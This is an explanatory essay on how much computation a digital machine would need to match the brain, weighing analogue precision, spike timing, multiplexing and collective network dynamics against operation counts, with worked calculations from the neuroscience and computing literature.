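Suppose a circuit represents a number as a voltage V on a capacitor, a component that stores charge. Heat makes the charge jiggle, so the voltage fluctuates around its intended value. The mean square of this fluctuation is kT/C, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature and C is the capacitance. The signal-to-noise ratio compares the power of the signal with the power of the noise, and power goes as the square of voltage:

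signal-to-noise ratio = V² ÷ (kT/C) = CV²/kT

The energy needed to charge the capacitor is CV², give or take a factor of two. So:

energy ≈ kT × signal-to-noise ratio

The number of bits N that such a signal can carry follows from a formula due to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory:

N = ½ log₂(1 + signal-to-noise ratio)

For N bits of precision, the signal-to-noise ratio has to be about 4^N, so each extra bit takes four times as much energy. An extra bit halves the spacing between the levels that must be told apart, so the noise must have half the amplitude and therefore a quarter of the power.

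Besides using more energy, a circuit can reduce noise by averaging over a longer time or over several copies of the same signal, but each extra bit takes four times as long or four times as many copies. Chemical signals follow a similar law. If a cell represents a quantity by an average of M molecules, and they come and go at random, their number typically fluctuates by about √M. The signal-to-noise ratio is then M²/M = M, so eight bits would take about 65,000 molecules.

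A digital circuit represents the same number with several wires, each of which only has to distinguish 0 from 1. An extra bit means an extra wire. The energy of an addition grows roughly with the number of bits. The energy of a multiplication grows roughly with its square, because each bit of one number has to meet each bit of the other. Relative to what each method needs at 4 bits, the energy grows as follows:

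| Precision | Analogue operation | Digital addition | Digital multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 bits | 256 | 2 | 4 |
| 12 bits | 65,536 | 3 | 9 |

Imagine an analogue multiplier that uses a hundredth of the energy of a digital one at 4 bits. At 8 bits, it needs 256 times as much as before and the digital circuit needs four times as much, so the analogue circuit now uses 64 per cent of the digital energy. At 9 bits it uses twice as much. Even if Mead's factor of 10^4 applied in full at 4 bits, it would be gone by 13. (Real circuits usually need far more energy than the thermal minimum, so the starting ratio is a matter for measurement.)

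In *Analog synthetic biology*, Sarpeshkar (2014) worked out how a yeast cell could add two numbers with an analogue or a digital circuit. In the analogue version, two genes produce the same protein, each at a rate set by one of the inputs, and the amount of protein gives the sum. Two genes are enough at any precision, though higher precision needs more molecules. The digital version needs a set of logic gates for every bit, and each gate produces its own protein. For N bits, it needs 17N − 7 proteins including the inputs, or 129 for 8 bits.

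With 20,000 molecules for a digital "1", the analogue version uses less energy up to nearly 10 bits. At that precision, a single addition would use almost the cell's whole energy budget in either version. If 2,000 molecules were enough for a "1", the crossover would fall to about 7 bits, though the gates would make more errors. The existence of a crossover doesn't depend on these numbers, but Sarpeshkar stresses that its exact position depends on the task and the technology, so the numbers can't be carried over to neurons.

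Measured gains in electronics have been smaller than Mead's factor. A hybrid computer described in *Investigation of Energy-Efficient Hybrid Analog/Digital Approximate Computation in Continuous Time* used less than a tenth of the energy of a microcontroller with the same error.

### Many noisy wires

If analogue circuits are best at low precision and digital circuits at high precision, a system that needs precision might combine them. Sarpeshkar (1998), in *Analog Versus Digital*, argued that the most efficient arrangement spreads information over many wires, with an optimal signal-to-noise ratio on each. He thought the brain probably works like this, and that its hybrid, distributed design is an underappreciated reason it can run on 12 watts.

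A toy calculation shows where the optimum comes from. Let each wire carry N bits, and suppose it needs 4^N units of energy to keep the noise down, plus a fixed 100 units just to exist. The energy per bit is then:

(4^N + 100) ÷ N

This comes to 104 for one bit per wire, 58 for two, 55 for three, 89 for four and 225 for five. Most of the energy goes on upkeep when each wire carries very little information, and on suppressing noise when it carries too much. If the upkeep were ten times larger, the best whole number of bits per wire would rise only from three to four, because the energy needed to suppress noise grows so steeply with each added bit. The numbers are invented, but any system that uses a substantial fixed amount of energy per wire will tend towards a few bits on each.

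The wires also have to interact. On an experimental chip that Sarpeshkar describes, four analogue units, each precise to 4 bits, add 16-bit numbers by passing information between them, much as people carry digits when adding by hand. By the fourfold rule, one 16-bit analogue unit would need about four million times as much energy as four 4-bit units, though the chip also uses some energy to pass information between its units.

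Noise causes a second problem when a computation has many steps. In a chain of analogue stages, each stage adds its own noise to the noise it receives. After 16 similar stages, the noise power is 16 times what one stage produces, and the signal has lost about two bits of precision. Digital circuits avoid this because each gate restores the signal, so a slightly low "1" comes out as a clean "1".

Spikes similarly keep noise from building up along the axon, because each one travels at full size, however noisy the graded inputs that triggered it. Noise can still shift a spike's timing or cause a spurious one. *Neuronal Spike Generation Mechanism as an Oversampling, Noise-shaping A-to-D converter* explores the hypothesis that the spike generator is an analogue-to-digital converter that encodes the smoothed sum of the synaptic currents in a form receiving neurons can decode with simple filters.

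This is a good explanation of why a brain might use so many slow and unreliable parts. It also limits how much the case for analogue processing can change an operation count, because if each wire carries only a few bits, a computer can simulate it without high precision.

### How precise synapses and voltages are

The best-known measurement of synaptic precision compares pairs of synapses that one axon makes on the same dendrite. Both synapses have received the same spikes and belong to the same receiving cell, so they should be equally strong if learning sets synaptic strength perfectly. In *Nanoconnectomic Upper Bound on the Variability of Synaptic Plasticity* (2015), Thomas Bartol and colleagues looked for such pairs in electron microscope images of the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. They used the size of the dendritic spine as a stand-in for strength and found that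 spines within a pair were close in size. The remaining differences were small enough, compared with the full range of sizes, to allow at least 26 distinguishable strengths, or at least 4.7 bits per synapse (log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7).

The number of distinguishable strengths depends on the standard used. Carlsmith notes that the earlier study used a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, at which an ideal observer correctly judges whether a signal is above or below a threshold 69 per cent of the time. A stricter standard would give fewer levels. Mohammad Samavat and colleagues' *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory* (2024) later sorted spine sizes into bins that don't overlap and found 24 of them, giving 4.1 to 4.59 bits. This agreement somewhat supports the method, but it isn't independent confirmation because the two research groups overlap. Both studies also measured size rather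 than electrical effect.

Other estimates that Carlsmith collected are mostly lower. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 survey cites evidence for 0.25 bits, about 1 bit, and 3 to 5 bits stored at each synapse. Zador suggests a few bits. Lahiri and Ganguli point to experiments in which a synapse seems to have as few as two distinguishable strengths, although they also cite work in which strength changed by smaller increments. The estimates probably differ partly because some concern how many strengths a synapse can take, while others concern how much information a network can usefully store in it.

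The neuroscientist Christof Koch puts the precision of the membrane potential at 6 to 7 bits, which agrees with Luo's figure of one part in 100 at best. Xue cites work that puts typical signal-to-noise ratios in the brain between 1 and 10, or about 0.5 to 1.7 bits by Shannon's formula. All of these figures fall in the range where analogue circuits do best.

Random release lowers the precision of a single event much further. If a synapse releases one packet of transmitter with probability 0.2, in line with the 20 per cent De Schutter mentioned, and otherwise releases nothing, its average response is 0.2 packets and the variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The signal-to-noise ratio is then 0.2² ÷ 0.16 = 0.25, which Shannon's formula converts to about 0.16 bits. One spike therefore carries very little information about the strength of the synapse to the receiving cell, however finely learning has set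 that strength.

Averaging over many spikes gives a neuron more information about a synapse's strength. To recover 4.7 bits, the signal-to-noise ratio must reach about 675, which at 0.25 per spike takes 2,700 spikes. That is nine minutes at 5 Hz and 45 minutes at 1 Hz. Bartol and colleagues likewise concluded that a synapse would have to average its activity over several minutes to achieve the precision they found. This is too slow for a neuron that has to respond within a fraction of a second. It can average across synapses instead, since it sums hundreds or thousands of inputs and their random errors partly cancel, but then no individual synapse needs to contribute 4.7 bits to the response.

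A standard floating-point number has 32 bits and a half-precision one has 16, both well beyond anything measured at a synapse. Carlsmith guesses that 8 would be adequate. An 8-bit multiplication needs a sixteenth of the energy of a 32-bit one, by the rule that multiplication energy grows with the square of the number of bits. Digital hardware can therefore also save energy by accepting low precision, so comparing brain events with full-precision FLOP exaggerates how much of the brain's advantage comes from being analogue.

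A simulation may need more digits in its intermediate steps than the biology has in its signals. If a program repeatedly adds very small changes to a low-precision number, as when simulating slow learning, it can round them all to zero. A few extra bits, or random rounding that is right on average, usually prevents this without greatly increasing the number of operations.

### Networks with exact real numbers

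All of this assumes that the brain's quantities are noisy. The strongest claim for analogue processing, that it can do things no digital computer can, comes from theorists who asked what an analogue computer could do without noise.

In *Analog Computation via Neural Networks* (1994), Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag studied networks of simple units with feedback connections. Each unit adds its weighted inputs and outputs the result, clipped to lie between 0 and 1. If every weight is a fraction, such a network can compute exactly what an ordinary digital computer with unlimited memory can. If the weights can be any real numbers, including those whose digits never end or repeat, it can also solve problems that no digital computer can.

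The extra power comes from the digits of the network's weights. If we number all possible computer programs, we can define a weight whose kth binary digit is 1 if the kth program eventually stops and 0 if it runs forever. Alan Turing proved that no program can work this out in general, but a network with that weight can look up the answer by repeatedly doubling a value, checking whether it exceeds a threshold and subtracting. Nobody has explained how a physical system would acquire such a weight, and a designer would have to know the answers already to set it.

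Even if we grant the weight, reading its kth digit takes about k bits of precision, so a quantity with Koch's 6 to 7 bits would reveal six or seven answers. By the fourfold rule, storing 100 bits as a single voltage at body temperature would take about 7 × 10^39 joules, more than the Sun gives off in half a million years.

In *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations* (1998), Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved that, under fairly general assumptions, even arbitrarily small amounts of analogue noise limit discrete-time analogue systems to the computational power of finite automata. A finite automaton has a fixed number of possible states, so it can check whether a string of brackets balances up to some depth, but not to unlimited depth. Their model covers networks of spiking neurons as well as networks with graded outputs.

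The same restriction applies to any real laptop, which has finite memory and so is also a finite automaton, with an enormous number of states. The theorem removes the brain's supposed advantage over digital machines but doesn't show that the brain is inferior to them. It also doesn't establish how many operations a digital machine needs to keep up with the brain.

### The cost of simulating continuous dynamics

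Anastasios Vergis, Kenneth Steiglitz and Bradley Dickinson took up that question in *The Complexity of Analog Computation* (1986). They proposed that a digital computer can simulate any analogue one efficiently, by which they meant in a time that grows only as a polynomial (some fixed power) of the resources the analogue machine uses. These resources include time, size and energy, so an analogue machine can't gain an advantage just by using, say, an enormous wheel. They proved this for machines described by well-behaved differential equations, a class that covers part of classical mechanics.

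They also designed a machine of gears and smooth cams whose shafts would turn to the solution of 3-SAT, a notoriously hard logic problem. If their thesis is true and problems of this kind have no fast digital solution, as most computer scientists believe, the machine must fail or need resources that grow faster than any polynomial. In practice, the gears might have to be impossibly precise. Their proof allows a large fixed overhead, so it doesn't establish how many FLOP a synapse is worth, but it does make it unlikely that the gap between analogue and digital grows that fast for ordinary physics.

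A recent result seems to point the other way. Fono, Wedlich and colleagues (2026), in *Complexity Theory meets Ordinary Differential Equations*, studied how long a digital computer needs to solve linear differential equations to a guaranteed accuracy. One of their examples is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, in which the accumulated input gradually leaks away:

τ_m dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + I

τ_s dI/dt = −I + I_e

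Without input, V settles at V_rest. I is the synaptic current and I_e is an external input. The theorem covers these two equations over a fixed period, without the spike and the reset. Under the theorem, there is some input I_e that a computer can calculate quickly, although it can't quickly calculate the neuron's response to that input. "Quickly" means that the time needed to compute a value to within 2^-n grows no faster than a polynomial in n.

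The theorem assumes that FP ≠ #P, which is widely believed but unproved. FP is the class of functions that a computer can calculate in polynomial time. #P is a class of counting problems, such as counting the ways to satisfy a list of logical conditions, in which any one candidate is easy to check but there may be exponentially many candidates. If FP ≠ #P, some of these counts cannot be calculated in polynomial time.

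A neuron accumulates its input, and Harvey Friedman showed in 1984 that an accumulated total can be hard to compute. Roughly, his argument divides a period into 2^n slots, one for each candidate solution, and adds a tiny bump to the input in each slot whose candidate works. The input at any moment is easy to compute because that requires checking only one candidate. The total depends on the number of bumps, so anyone who could compute it precisely could also count the solutions.

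This picture also shows why the theorem may have little bearing on brains. With n = 20, there are about a million slots, and one bump changes the total by less than a millionth. Noise of one part in 100 in a membrane potential would hide that change. Fono and colleagues themselves point out that the slowdown may be negligible if low accuracy is enough, and that it may appear only after the neuron has reached its threshold. The theorem is also about the worst case, and its proof doesn't identify which inputs cause the slowdown.

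Typical neuron models receive spikes, which are much simpler than Friedman's inputs. Between two spikes, I decays exponentially and V follows a sum of two exponentials, so an event-driven program needs only a few operations per spike. Fono and colleagues accept that the problem may be efficiently solvable for inputs restricted in a similar way, but they leave the question open.

The same theorem applies to a simple filter made of a resistor and a capacitor, but this doesn't mean the filter can outperform a supercomputer. The theorem compares a digital computer with an ideal equation, which the physical filter doesn't solve exactly either. Thermal noise limits the filter's precision, and the energy it would need to deliver n correct bits grows as 4^n. A digital computer can match the precision of a membrane potential without much difficulty. Even the crudest step-by-step method, whose error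 shrinks in proportion to the step size, reaches 1 per cent accuracy with roughly 100 steps per time constant, and better methods need far fewer.

The case for analogue processing mainly supports the view that the brain's hardware needs little energy. At a few bits of precision, a membrane that sums currents can use much less energy than a digital adder and multiplier. The same low precision limits the number of digits a computer needs to imitate the membrane. The analogue case also gives some support to higher estimates of the computation needed to simulate a brain. Sarpeshkar's 50 FLOP per event is a reasonable allowance if synapses differ in their timing, but an overestimate if a program can share the filtering between synapses. The analogue case doesn't support the idea that brains compute what digital machines can't, since that would need exact quantities and the brain's are noisy.

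## The case for spike timing and time multiplexing

All of a neuron's spikes look much alike, so a spike's height carries almost no information to the receiving cell. Its arrival time can vary continuously, but operation counts don't include timing. A thousand spikes count as a thousand synaptic events whether they arrive evenly, at random or in an intricate pattern. Some neuroscientists think much of the brain's computation depends on the pattern of spike times.

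The alternative is a rate code, in which only the number of spikes over some period matters. Carlsmith quotes the neuroscientist Romain Brette, who called the dispute unsettled in a 2015 review. Carlsmith guesses that rates are enough in many contexts but not all.

### What a neuron can do with arrival times

A neuron is sensitive to timing because its membrane leaks. Suppose two inputs each raise the membrane potential by 10 millivolts, the threshold is 15 millivolts above rest, and each effect fades with a time constant of 10 milliseconds. If the two spikes arrive together, the potential rises by 20 millivolts and the neuron fires. If the second arrives 10 milliseconds after the first, only 3.7 millivolts of the first effect remain, so the total is 13.7 millivolts and the neuron does not fire. It fires only if the gap is less than about 7 milliseconds. Neuroscientists call this coincidence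 detection. Single synapses usually have much smaller effects than 10 millivolts, so more spikes have to coincide.

The speed of vision is often cited as evidence that the brain uses this sensitivity. Grimaldi, Gruel and colleagues (2024), in *Precise spiking motifs in neurobiological and neuromorphic data*, review experiments in which Simon Thorpe's group briefly showed people photographs and asked whether they contained an animal. People were right more than 95 per cent of the time, and when they could answer with an eye movement, they sometimes did so after only about 120 milliseconds. A response within 200 milliseconds would involve about ten stages of processing, and a spike takes about 10 milliseconds to travel from one stage to the next, which leaves each neuron time for very few spikes. A neuron firing at less than 100 Hz would need at least 20 to 30 milliseconds to convey even a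 rough estimate of its rate to the next stage.

Thorpe suggested that the first spikes carry the message. Neurons with the strongest input reach their thresholds soonest, so the order in which they fire ranks their inputs. Ten neurons that each fire once can do so in 3,628,800 different orders, enough to encode almost 22 bits, but their spike counts are the same for every order. Some evidence for such codes comes from the retina, where the delay before a cell responds varies with the pattern of light falling on it.

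Fast vision rules out slow averaging by single neurons, but not a rate code spread over a large group, because a receiving cell can count spikes across many neurons instead of waiting for one neuron to fire repeatedly. A thousand similar neurons firing at 50 Hz produce about 500 spikes in 10 milliseconds, with a random error of about √500 ≈ 22, or 4.5 per cent.

### Patterns made by delays

Spikes also take time to travel. Delays along axons in the mammalian cortex range from 0.1 to 44 milliseconds, and the delay between any pair of neurons is reproducible to within a millisecond. *Polychronization* (Izhikevich, 2006) argued that these delays let the same neurons send different messages. In its example, neurons b, c and d all connect to neuron a, with delays of 1, 5 and 9 milliseconds. Their spikes reach neuron a together only if d fires first, c fires 4 milliseconds later and b fires 4 milliseconds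 after that. The same three neurons also connect to neuron e, with delays of 8, 5 and 1 milliseconds, so e responds when b fires first, then c, then d. If all three fire at once, their spikes arrive at different times and neither a nor e responds strongly.

Izhikevich calls such patterns polychronous, meaning the spikes occur at fixed times relative to each other but not simultaneously. To see whether they would form by themselves, he simulated 1,000 neurons, each connected at random to about 100 others, with fixed delays of 1 to 20 milliseconds. A learning rule strengthened an excitatory synapse when its spike arrived shortly before the receiving cell fired, and weakened it when the spike arrived shortly after. More than 5,000 polychronous groups emerged. The average group had 25 neurons, and the average neuron belonged to 131 groups. When he repeatedly stimulated 40 of the neurons in one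 order and in the reverse order, 25 new groups formed, 15 for the first order and 10 for the second.

Izhikevich describes this as an unprecedented memory capacity, because the groups far outnumber the neurons. But the groups overlap heavily, so they can't all store independent memories, and the network had about 100,000 synapses, many more than it had groups. Each presentation of a learned pattern activated only a random two or three of its groups. The groups that lasted through a 24-hour simulation did become active more often than they would in a time-reversed record of the same spikes, which suggests they weren't a product of chance. But he estimates that less than 4 per cent of an average neuron's spikes were part of any group's activity. His method for finding groups also requires knowing every connection and delay in advance, so it works only on simulations. He argues that real cortex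 has all the same ingredients, so it must form such groups too unless something prevents it.

He also asks why the brain would keep its delays so precise if timing didn't matter. The precision may come automatically, because an axon whose length and thickness stay the same will have about the same delay from one spike to the next.

The simulation needed little computation. Izhikevich's 1 GHz PC took 6 hours to simulate 24 hours of activity, or about 250,000 clock ticks per neuron for each simulated second. The delays themselves add almost nothing to the FLOP/s, because the program only has to store each one and deliver the spike later. Storing them could take substantial memory, though. If each of the 10^14 to 10^15 synapses in a human brain had its own delay of 1 to 20 milliseconds, the delays would take about 4.3 bits each, or 54 to 540 terabytes altogether.

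### Maass's result

Wolfgang Maass, who later helped prove the theorem about noise in analogue networks, found a more formal advantage of timing. His *Networks of Spiking Neurons* (1997) compared spiking neurons with two simpler kinds of unit. Threshold gates add up weighted inputs and output 0 or 1. Sigmoid units also add up weighted inputs, but their output varies smoothly with the total.

One of his tasks is to compare two lists of n bits and output 1 if both lists have a 1 in the same position. A single spiking neuron can do this with the right delays. The two inputs for the first position arrive together, then the two for the second position, and so on, with enough time between pairs for each effect to fade. If the threshold is 1.5 times the effect of one spike, the neuron fires only when both inputs in a pair spike.

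Threshold gates find this much harder:

number of gates ≥ n ÷ log₂(n + 1)

With n = 5,000, the neuron has 10,000 inputs and the circuit needs at least 407 gates. The proof fixes the second list and considers how the circuit responds to the first. There are 2^n possible second lists, and the circuit must behave differently for each. Maass shows that one gate can distinguish at most n + 1 groups of second lists, so s gates can distinguish at most (n + 1)^s. This number must be at least 2^n, which gives the formula.

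Maass's better-known figure comes from a task in which each input neuron represents a number by when it fires. The task is to detect whether any two numbers are equal, so a spiking neuron only has to detect coincident spikes. Because two spikes are seldom enough to make a cortical neuron fire, Maass also considered a version that requires six coincident spikes, arriving at two blocks of three adjacent synapses. He proved that a network of sigmoid units would need at least 1,663 hidden units (units between the input and the output) to match a spiking neuron with 10,000 synapses on this version.

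Maass counted units, not operations, so needing over a thousand artificial neurons to match one spiking neuron doesn't mean that operation counts are too low by a similar factor. A computer doesn't have to use sigmoid units. If each of the 1,663 sigmoid units were connected to all 10,000 inputs, the network would perform about 17 million multiplications. A program that imitates the spiking neuron directly only has to shrink the membrane potential, add a weight and check the threshold each time a spike arrives. That takes about five operations per spike, well within Carlsmith's range of 1 to 100 FLOP per event, or 50,000 for the whole task. The result is a good reason not to convert neurons into sigmoid units before counting operations, but it gives no reason to assign more operations to each spike.

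Cortical neurons also probably could not perform these tasks at that size. For the list-matching task, 5,000 pairs arriving 10 milliseconds apart would take 50 seconds, while the longest cortical delay Izhikevich lists is 44 milliseconds. In the six-spike version, the neuron has to stay silent when no more than three spikes arrive within the time it takes an input's effect to fade. If this time is 10 milliseconds, a neuron with 10,000 synapses, each receiving an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, would receive an average of 10 to 100 spikes in that time, so it would hardly ever receive few enough for Maass's task to require silence.

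Spiking neurons don't always outperform threshold gates. A network of Maass's simplest spiking neurons, whose inputs switch on and off abruptly, can't test whether two numbers add up to a third at any size, but a handful of threshold gates can. Spiking neurons with more realistic, gradually changing responses don't have this limitation.

*A theoretical basis for efficient computations with noisy spiking neurons* (Jonke, Habenschuss and Maass, 2014) reports another advantage of timing, in the travelling salesman problem of finding the shortest route through a set of cities. The network searches at random. Each stop on the route has its own group of neurons, and the active neuron in the group indicates which city is visited. A spike keeps its neuron active for only 10 milliseconds, so a group sometimes briefly represents no city. When this happens to several groups at once, the network can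 jump to a very different route instead of getting stuck near a mediocre one. It needed fewer steps than a comparable non-spiking network. But Jonke and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary software already solves such problems very efficiently, and that their method is of interest only to people who want to use spiking hardware, for example to save power.

### How much information timing adds

Information theory puts an upper limit on what the timing of a spike can convey. Suppose a neuron fires at random at an average rate r, and the receiver can measure arrival times to a precision of Δt. Divide time into slots of length Δt. The probability of a spike in any one slot is p = r × Δt, and if p is small, each slot carries about p × log₂(e/p) bits, where e ≈ 2.718. On average there is one spike in every 1/p slots, so:

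bits per spike ≈ log₂(e ÷ (r × Δt))

At 1 Hz, this gives 8.1 bits for a precision of 10 milliseconds and 11.4 bits for 1 millisecond. A receiver that only counted the spikes arriving each second would get at most about 1.9 bits per second from the same neuron. Timing could therefore carry four to six times as much information as a spike count.

These limits assume that the neuron controls its timing perfectly and that no spikes get lost. If a synapse passes on only 20 per cent of spikes at random, it delivers about 2 of the 11.4 bits. A neuron can compensate by making several synapses on the same target, but each one adds to the count of synaptic events.

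The formula also implies diminishing returns to precision, because each tenfold improvement in timing adds only log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits per spike. In a simulation that updates everything at a fixed time step, the same improvement takes ten times as many updates. Updating 10^14 to 10^15 synapses every millisecond takes 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second, and a time step of a tenth of a millisecond would raise this to between 10^18 and 10^19. An event-driven program only has to store each arrival time with three or four more binary digits.

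### Fixed time steps or events

The right counting method depends on what happens between spikes. If nothing changes at a synapse, or if the change can be calculated from a formula, the program can skip the idle steps without losing anything, and the standard count of synaptic events is right.

Neurons are different because they collect spikes from all their synapses. At average rates of 0.1 to 1 Hz, a neuron with 10,000 synapses receives 1 to 10 spikes per millisecond, so updating it every millisecond wastes little computation. A 2009 cortical simulation by Ananthanarayanan and colleagues, which Carlsmith describes, combines the two methods by updating neurons at fixed time steps and synapses only when spikes arrive. Simulating a whole brain of Izhikevich's model neurons this way would take about 10^15 FLOP/s for the neurons, plus whatever the synaptic events require. Reducing the time step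 to a tenth of a millisecond would raise the figure for neurons to 10^16 FLOP/s without changing the figure for synapses. Precise timing could therefore raise a low estimate by about one order of magnitude, but it doesn't justify an estimate of 10^18 FLOP/s.

The higher figure would be right if the variables inside each synapse kept interacting between spikes, as they may in learning. It would also be right for a computer that can't skip idle synapses. Many existing programs have this limitation and multiply by zero when an artificial neuron is inactive, but Carlsmith sees it as an engineering challenge rather than something the brain's tasks require. Event-driven programs, which do skip idle synapses, have to keep spikes in order and fetch data from scattered places in memory, and a FLOP/s figure leaves out both.

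A rate code might reduce the estimate. At 1 Hz, a single neuron takes about ten seconds to fire ten times, so a fast rate code has to use groups of neurons. A hundred interchangeable neurons would fire ten spikes between them in a tenth of a second. If the cells they connect to respond only to the total, a program could replace the hundred neurons with one number.

### Several signals on one channel

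Time multiplexing sends several signals over one channel by giving each its own time slots. Telephone networks use it to carry many calls on one line. If neurons do the same, each could take part in several computations, and it might seem that an operation count should be multiplied by the number of computations.

Suppose a neuron has eight time slots and can either fire or stay silent in each, which allows 2^8 = 256 messages. If it gives four slots to each of two signals, each signal has 2^4 = 16 possible messages, and together they have 16 × 16 = 256, the same as before. Time multiplexing here divides the neuron's capacity without increasing it, and the receiver now also needs to know which slots belong to which signal.

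With a rate code, splitting a neuron's time between two signals makes each signal noisier. A neuron that fires at random at an average of 50 Hz produces about 10 spikes in 200 milliseconds, give or take 3.2, an error of 32 per cent. If it spends half that time on each signal, it produces about 5 spikes for each, give or take 2.2, and the error rises to 45 per cent.

The best experimental evidence for multiplexing comes from neurons responding to two stimuli at once. Suppose a neuron fires 20 times in response to sound A and 60 times in response to sound B, and averages 40 when both play. It might fire about 40 times on every trial, or it might respond to A on some trials and to B on others. If firing is random, the spike counts would have a standard deviation of about 6 in the first case and about 21 in the second. Caruso, Mohl and colleagues (2018), in *Single neurons may encode simultaneous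 stimuli by switching between activity patterns*, looked for this kind of difference in the inferior colliculus, a hearing centre in the midbrain, of monkeys that heard one or two sounds at a time. They reported that some neurons switched. A follow-up, *Multiple objects evoke fluctuating responses in several regions of the visual pathway*, lists similar findings in the primary visual cortex, visual area V4 and a region that responds to faces. The neurons switch between firing rates, so this kind of multiplexing doesn't depend on millisecond timing.

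John Lisman and Marco Idiart proposed a faster kind in 1995 to explain short-term memory. The brain has slow theta rhythms of several cycles per second and faster gamma rhythms of around 40. In their model, the neurons that represent one remembered item fire together in one gamma cycle, the neurons for the next item fire in the next cycle, and the sequence repeats with each theta cycle. A theta cycle at 6 Hz lasts 167 milliseconds and a gamma cycle at 40 Hz lasts 25, so six or seven items fit. This is close to the classic estimate that short-term memory holds about seven items. The agreement is suggestive, but both rhythms vary in frequency and there are other explanations for the limit. The model also illustrates shared capacity, because an extra item has to wait for a free gamma cycle.

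In a third proposal, from 2018, Richard Naud and Henning Sprekeler treat single spikes and bursts, which are rapid volleys of a few spikes, as separate channels. Many cortical neurons receive one set of inputs near the cell body and another on distant dendrites, and are more likely to fire a burst when both are active. If a single spike or a whole burst counts as one event, a group of these neurons could encode the first input in the rate of events and the second in the fraction of events that are bursts. Some synapses weaken when spikes arrive in quick succession and others strengthen, so different receiving cells could respond to different channels. Naud and Sprekeler's simulations show that the scheme can work, but not how much the brain relies on it.

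Synchrony might provide another channel. *Multiplexed coding using differentially synchronized spikes* (Al-Basha, Lankarany and colleagues, 2018) describes simulations in which the rate of scattered spikes encoded the strength of a slowly changing stimulus, while spikes that many neurons fired together marked sudden changes.

All these schemes might help explain how the brain does so much with a limited number of cells. But none of them changes the number of synaptic events, because each spike counts once whichever signal it belongs to, and a burst of three counts as three. Computers already multiplex much more than brains do, since one arithmetic unit can work on different data billions of times per second.

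### How precise the brain's timing is

Some neurons use precise timing. Barn owls locate prey partly by the difference between a sound's arrival times at the two ears. If the ears are 5 centimetres apart, the difference is at most about 150 microseconds, so a simulation with a time step of 1 millisecond would miss it. But detecting the difference takes little computation. A program could sample the sound at each ear 100,000 times per second and compare the two recordings at 31 different shifts, from −150 to +150 microseconds. With one multiplication and one addition per comparison, this takes about 6 million FLOP/s for each band of frequencies. With 100 bands, the total is under 10^9 FLOP/s.

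The precision of spike timing in the cortex is much less clear. A cortical neuron's spikes usually vary when an experimenter repeats the same stimulus, and defenders of rate codes take this as a sign that exact timing can't matter much. Grimaldi and colleagues complicate this argument by describing experiments in which a neuron can evidently fire at precise times when its input is precisely timed. When researchers inject a steady current into a neuron in a slice of cortex, the first spike comes at a reliable time, but later ones drift from one repetition to the next. If the current fluctuates rapidly and they replay the same fluctuations, the spikes recur at nearly the same times.

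Brette replies to the argument from variability that a response can vary without being random. An experimenter controls the stimulus but not the rest of the brain, and the neuron may be responding reliably to something the experimenter can't see. Caruso's switching neurons may be an example, since they would look merely noisy to someone who didn't know they had two sounds to represent. Izhikevich makes a similar point about polychronous groups. If a group becomes active at a certain phase of the gamma rhythm, and the stimulus arrives at a random phase, the spikes will look scattered relative to the stimulus even if they are precisely timed relative to one another.

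Brette's reply rebuts an argument against timing codes but doesn't provide one in their favour. Hidden causes could explain variable firing rates just as well as they could explain variable spike timing, and nobody knows how much of the variability they account for.

In a 2007 simulation, Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman altered one spike out of millions, and within half a second the whole network's firing had reorganised. Noise constantly adds, removes or shifts spikes in real brains, yet they keep working. If they are as sensitive as the simulation, they can't depend on a precise pattern of spikes that lasts for half a second or more. Shorter patterns might survive, such as Izhikevich's polychronous groups, which typically last less than 100 milliseconds. Izhikevich and Edelman were unsure how to interpret the result, but it suggests that a machine equivalent to the brain needn't reproduce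 the exact spikes of any particular brain, since that brain wouldn't reproduce them itself after a tiny disturbance.

Carlsmith also points to brain implants that read a person's intended movements from the cortex. Some of them only count spikes in periods of 20 or 100 milliseconds. Their success shows that firing rates carry useful information about movement, but the brain's own cells may use different features of the same signals.

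Finding information in the timing of recorded spikes doesn't establish that other neurons use it. To settle the matter, an experiment would have to change the timing of spikes without changing their number. The technology for a small version of this experiment already exists. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry* describes a study in slices of mouse cortex in which researchers used light to stimulate ten chosen neurons individually. They encoded the same two-valued signal in either the rate or the synchrony of the light pulses, and measured how much of the signal reached different types of inhibitory neuron.

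To test what the cortex relies on, researchers would need to do something similar in an awake animal performing a task. They could record the spikes of the neurons involved, then replay them with each spike shifted at random by up to 1, 5, 20 or 100 milliseconds, keeping each neuron's number of spikes the same. The smallest shift that impaired the animal's performance would show how much precision the task needs. They would have to repeat this in several areas and control enough neurons that the others couldn't compensate. Simulated neurons would probably need far fewer than 1,000 updates per second if performance held up with shifts of 20 milliseconds, but at least that many if shifts of 1 millisecond impaired it.

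## The case for collective dynamics

Rhythms, travelling waves and stable patterns of activity are properties of networks of neurons rather than single neurons, just as pressure is a property of a gas rather than a single molecule. Some people conclude that a count of what happens at each synapse must leave out what the network does as a whole.

Scientists call such patterns emergent. Ramezanian Panahi, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2021), in *Generative Models of Brain Dynamics*, define emergence as collective behaviour that you can't deduce from the sum of the behaviour of the parts. The sum of what each neuron does in isolation leaves out which neurons affect which others, so it won't reveal a wave. A simulation includes those connections. If it reproduces how every neuron responds to its inputs, and delivers every output to the right cells at the right times, the wave will appear without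 anyone programming it. Simulating the wave takes no arithmetic beyond what the computer already does for the neurons and synapses.

Izhikevich and Edelman's 2008 simulation of the cortex is an example. It combined 22 basic types of simplified neuron with a map of connections based partly on brain scans. Ramezanian Panahi and colleagues report that it produced self-sustained activity, chaos, avalanches of spikes, and delta, alpha and beta rhythms similar to those of a human brain.

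Collective behaviour can even reduce the computation needed to simulate a system. A cubic centimetre of gas contains about 10^19 molecules, but predicting its pressure takes only a few operations if you know its temperature and density. Neural mass models simplify the brain in a similar way, replacing a whole population of neurons with a few averages. This works only if the averages preserve the information that the rest of the brain uses.

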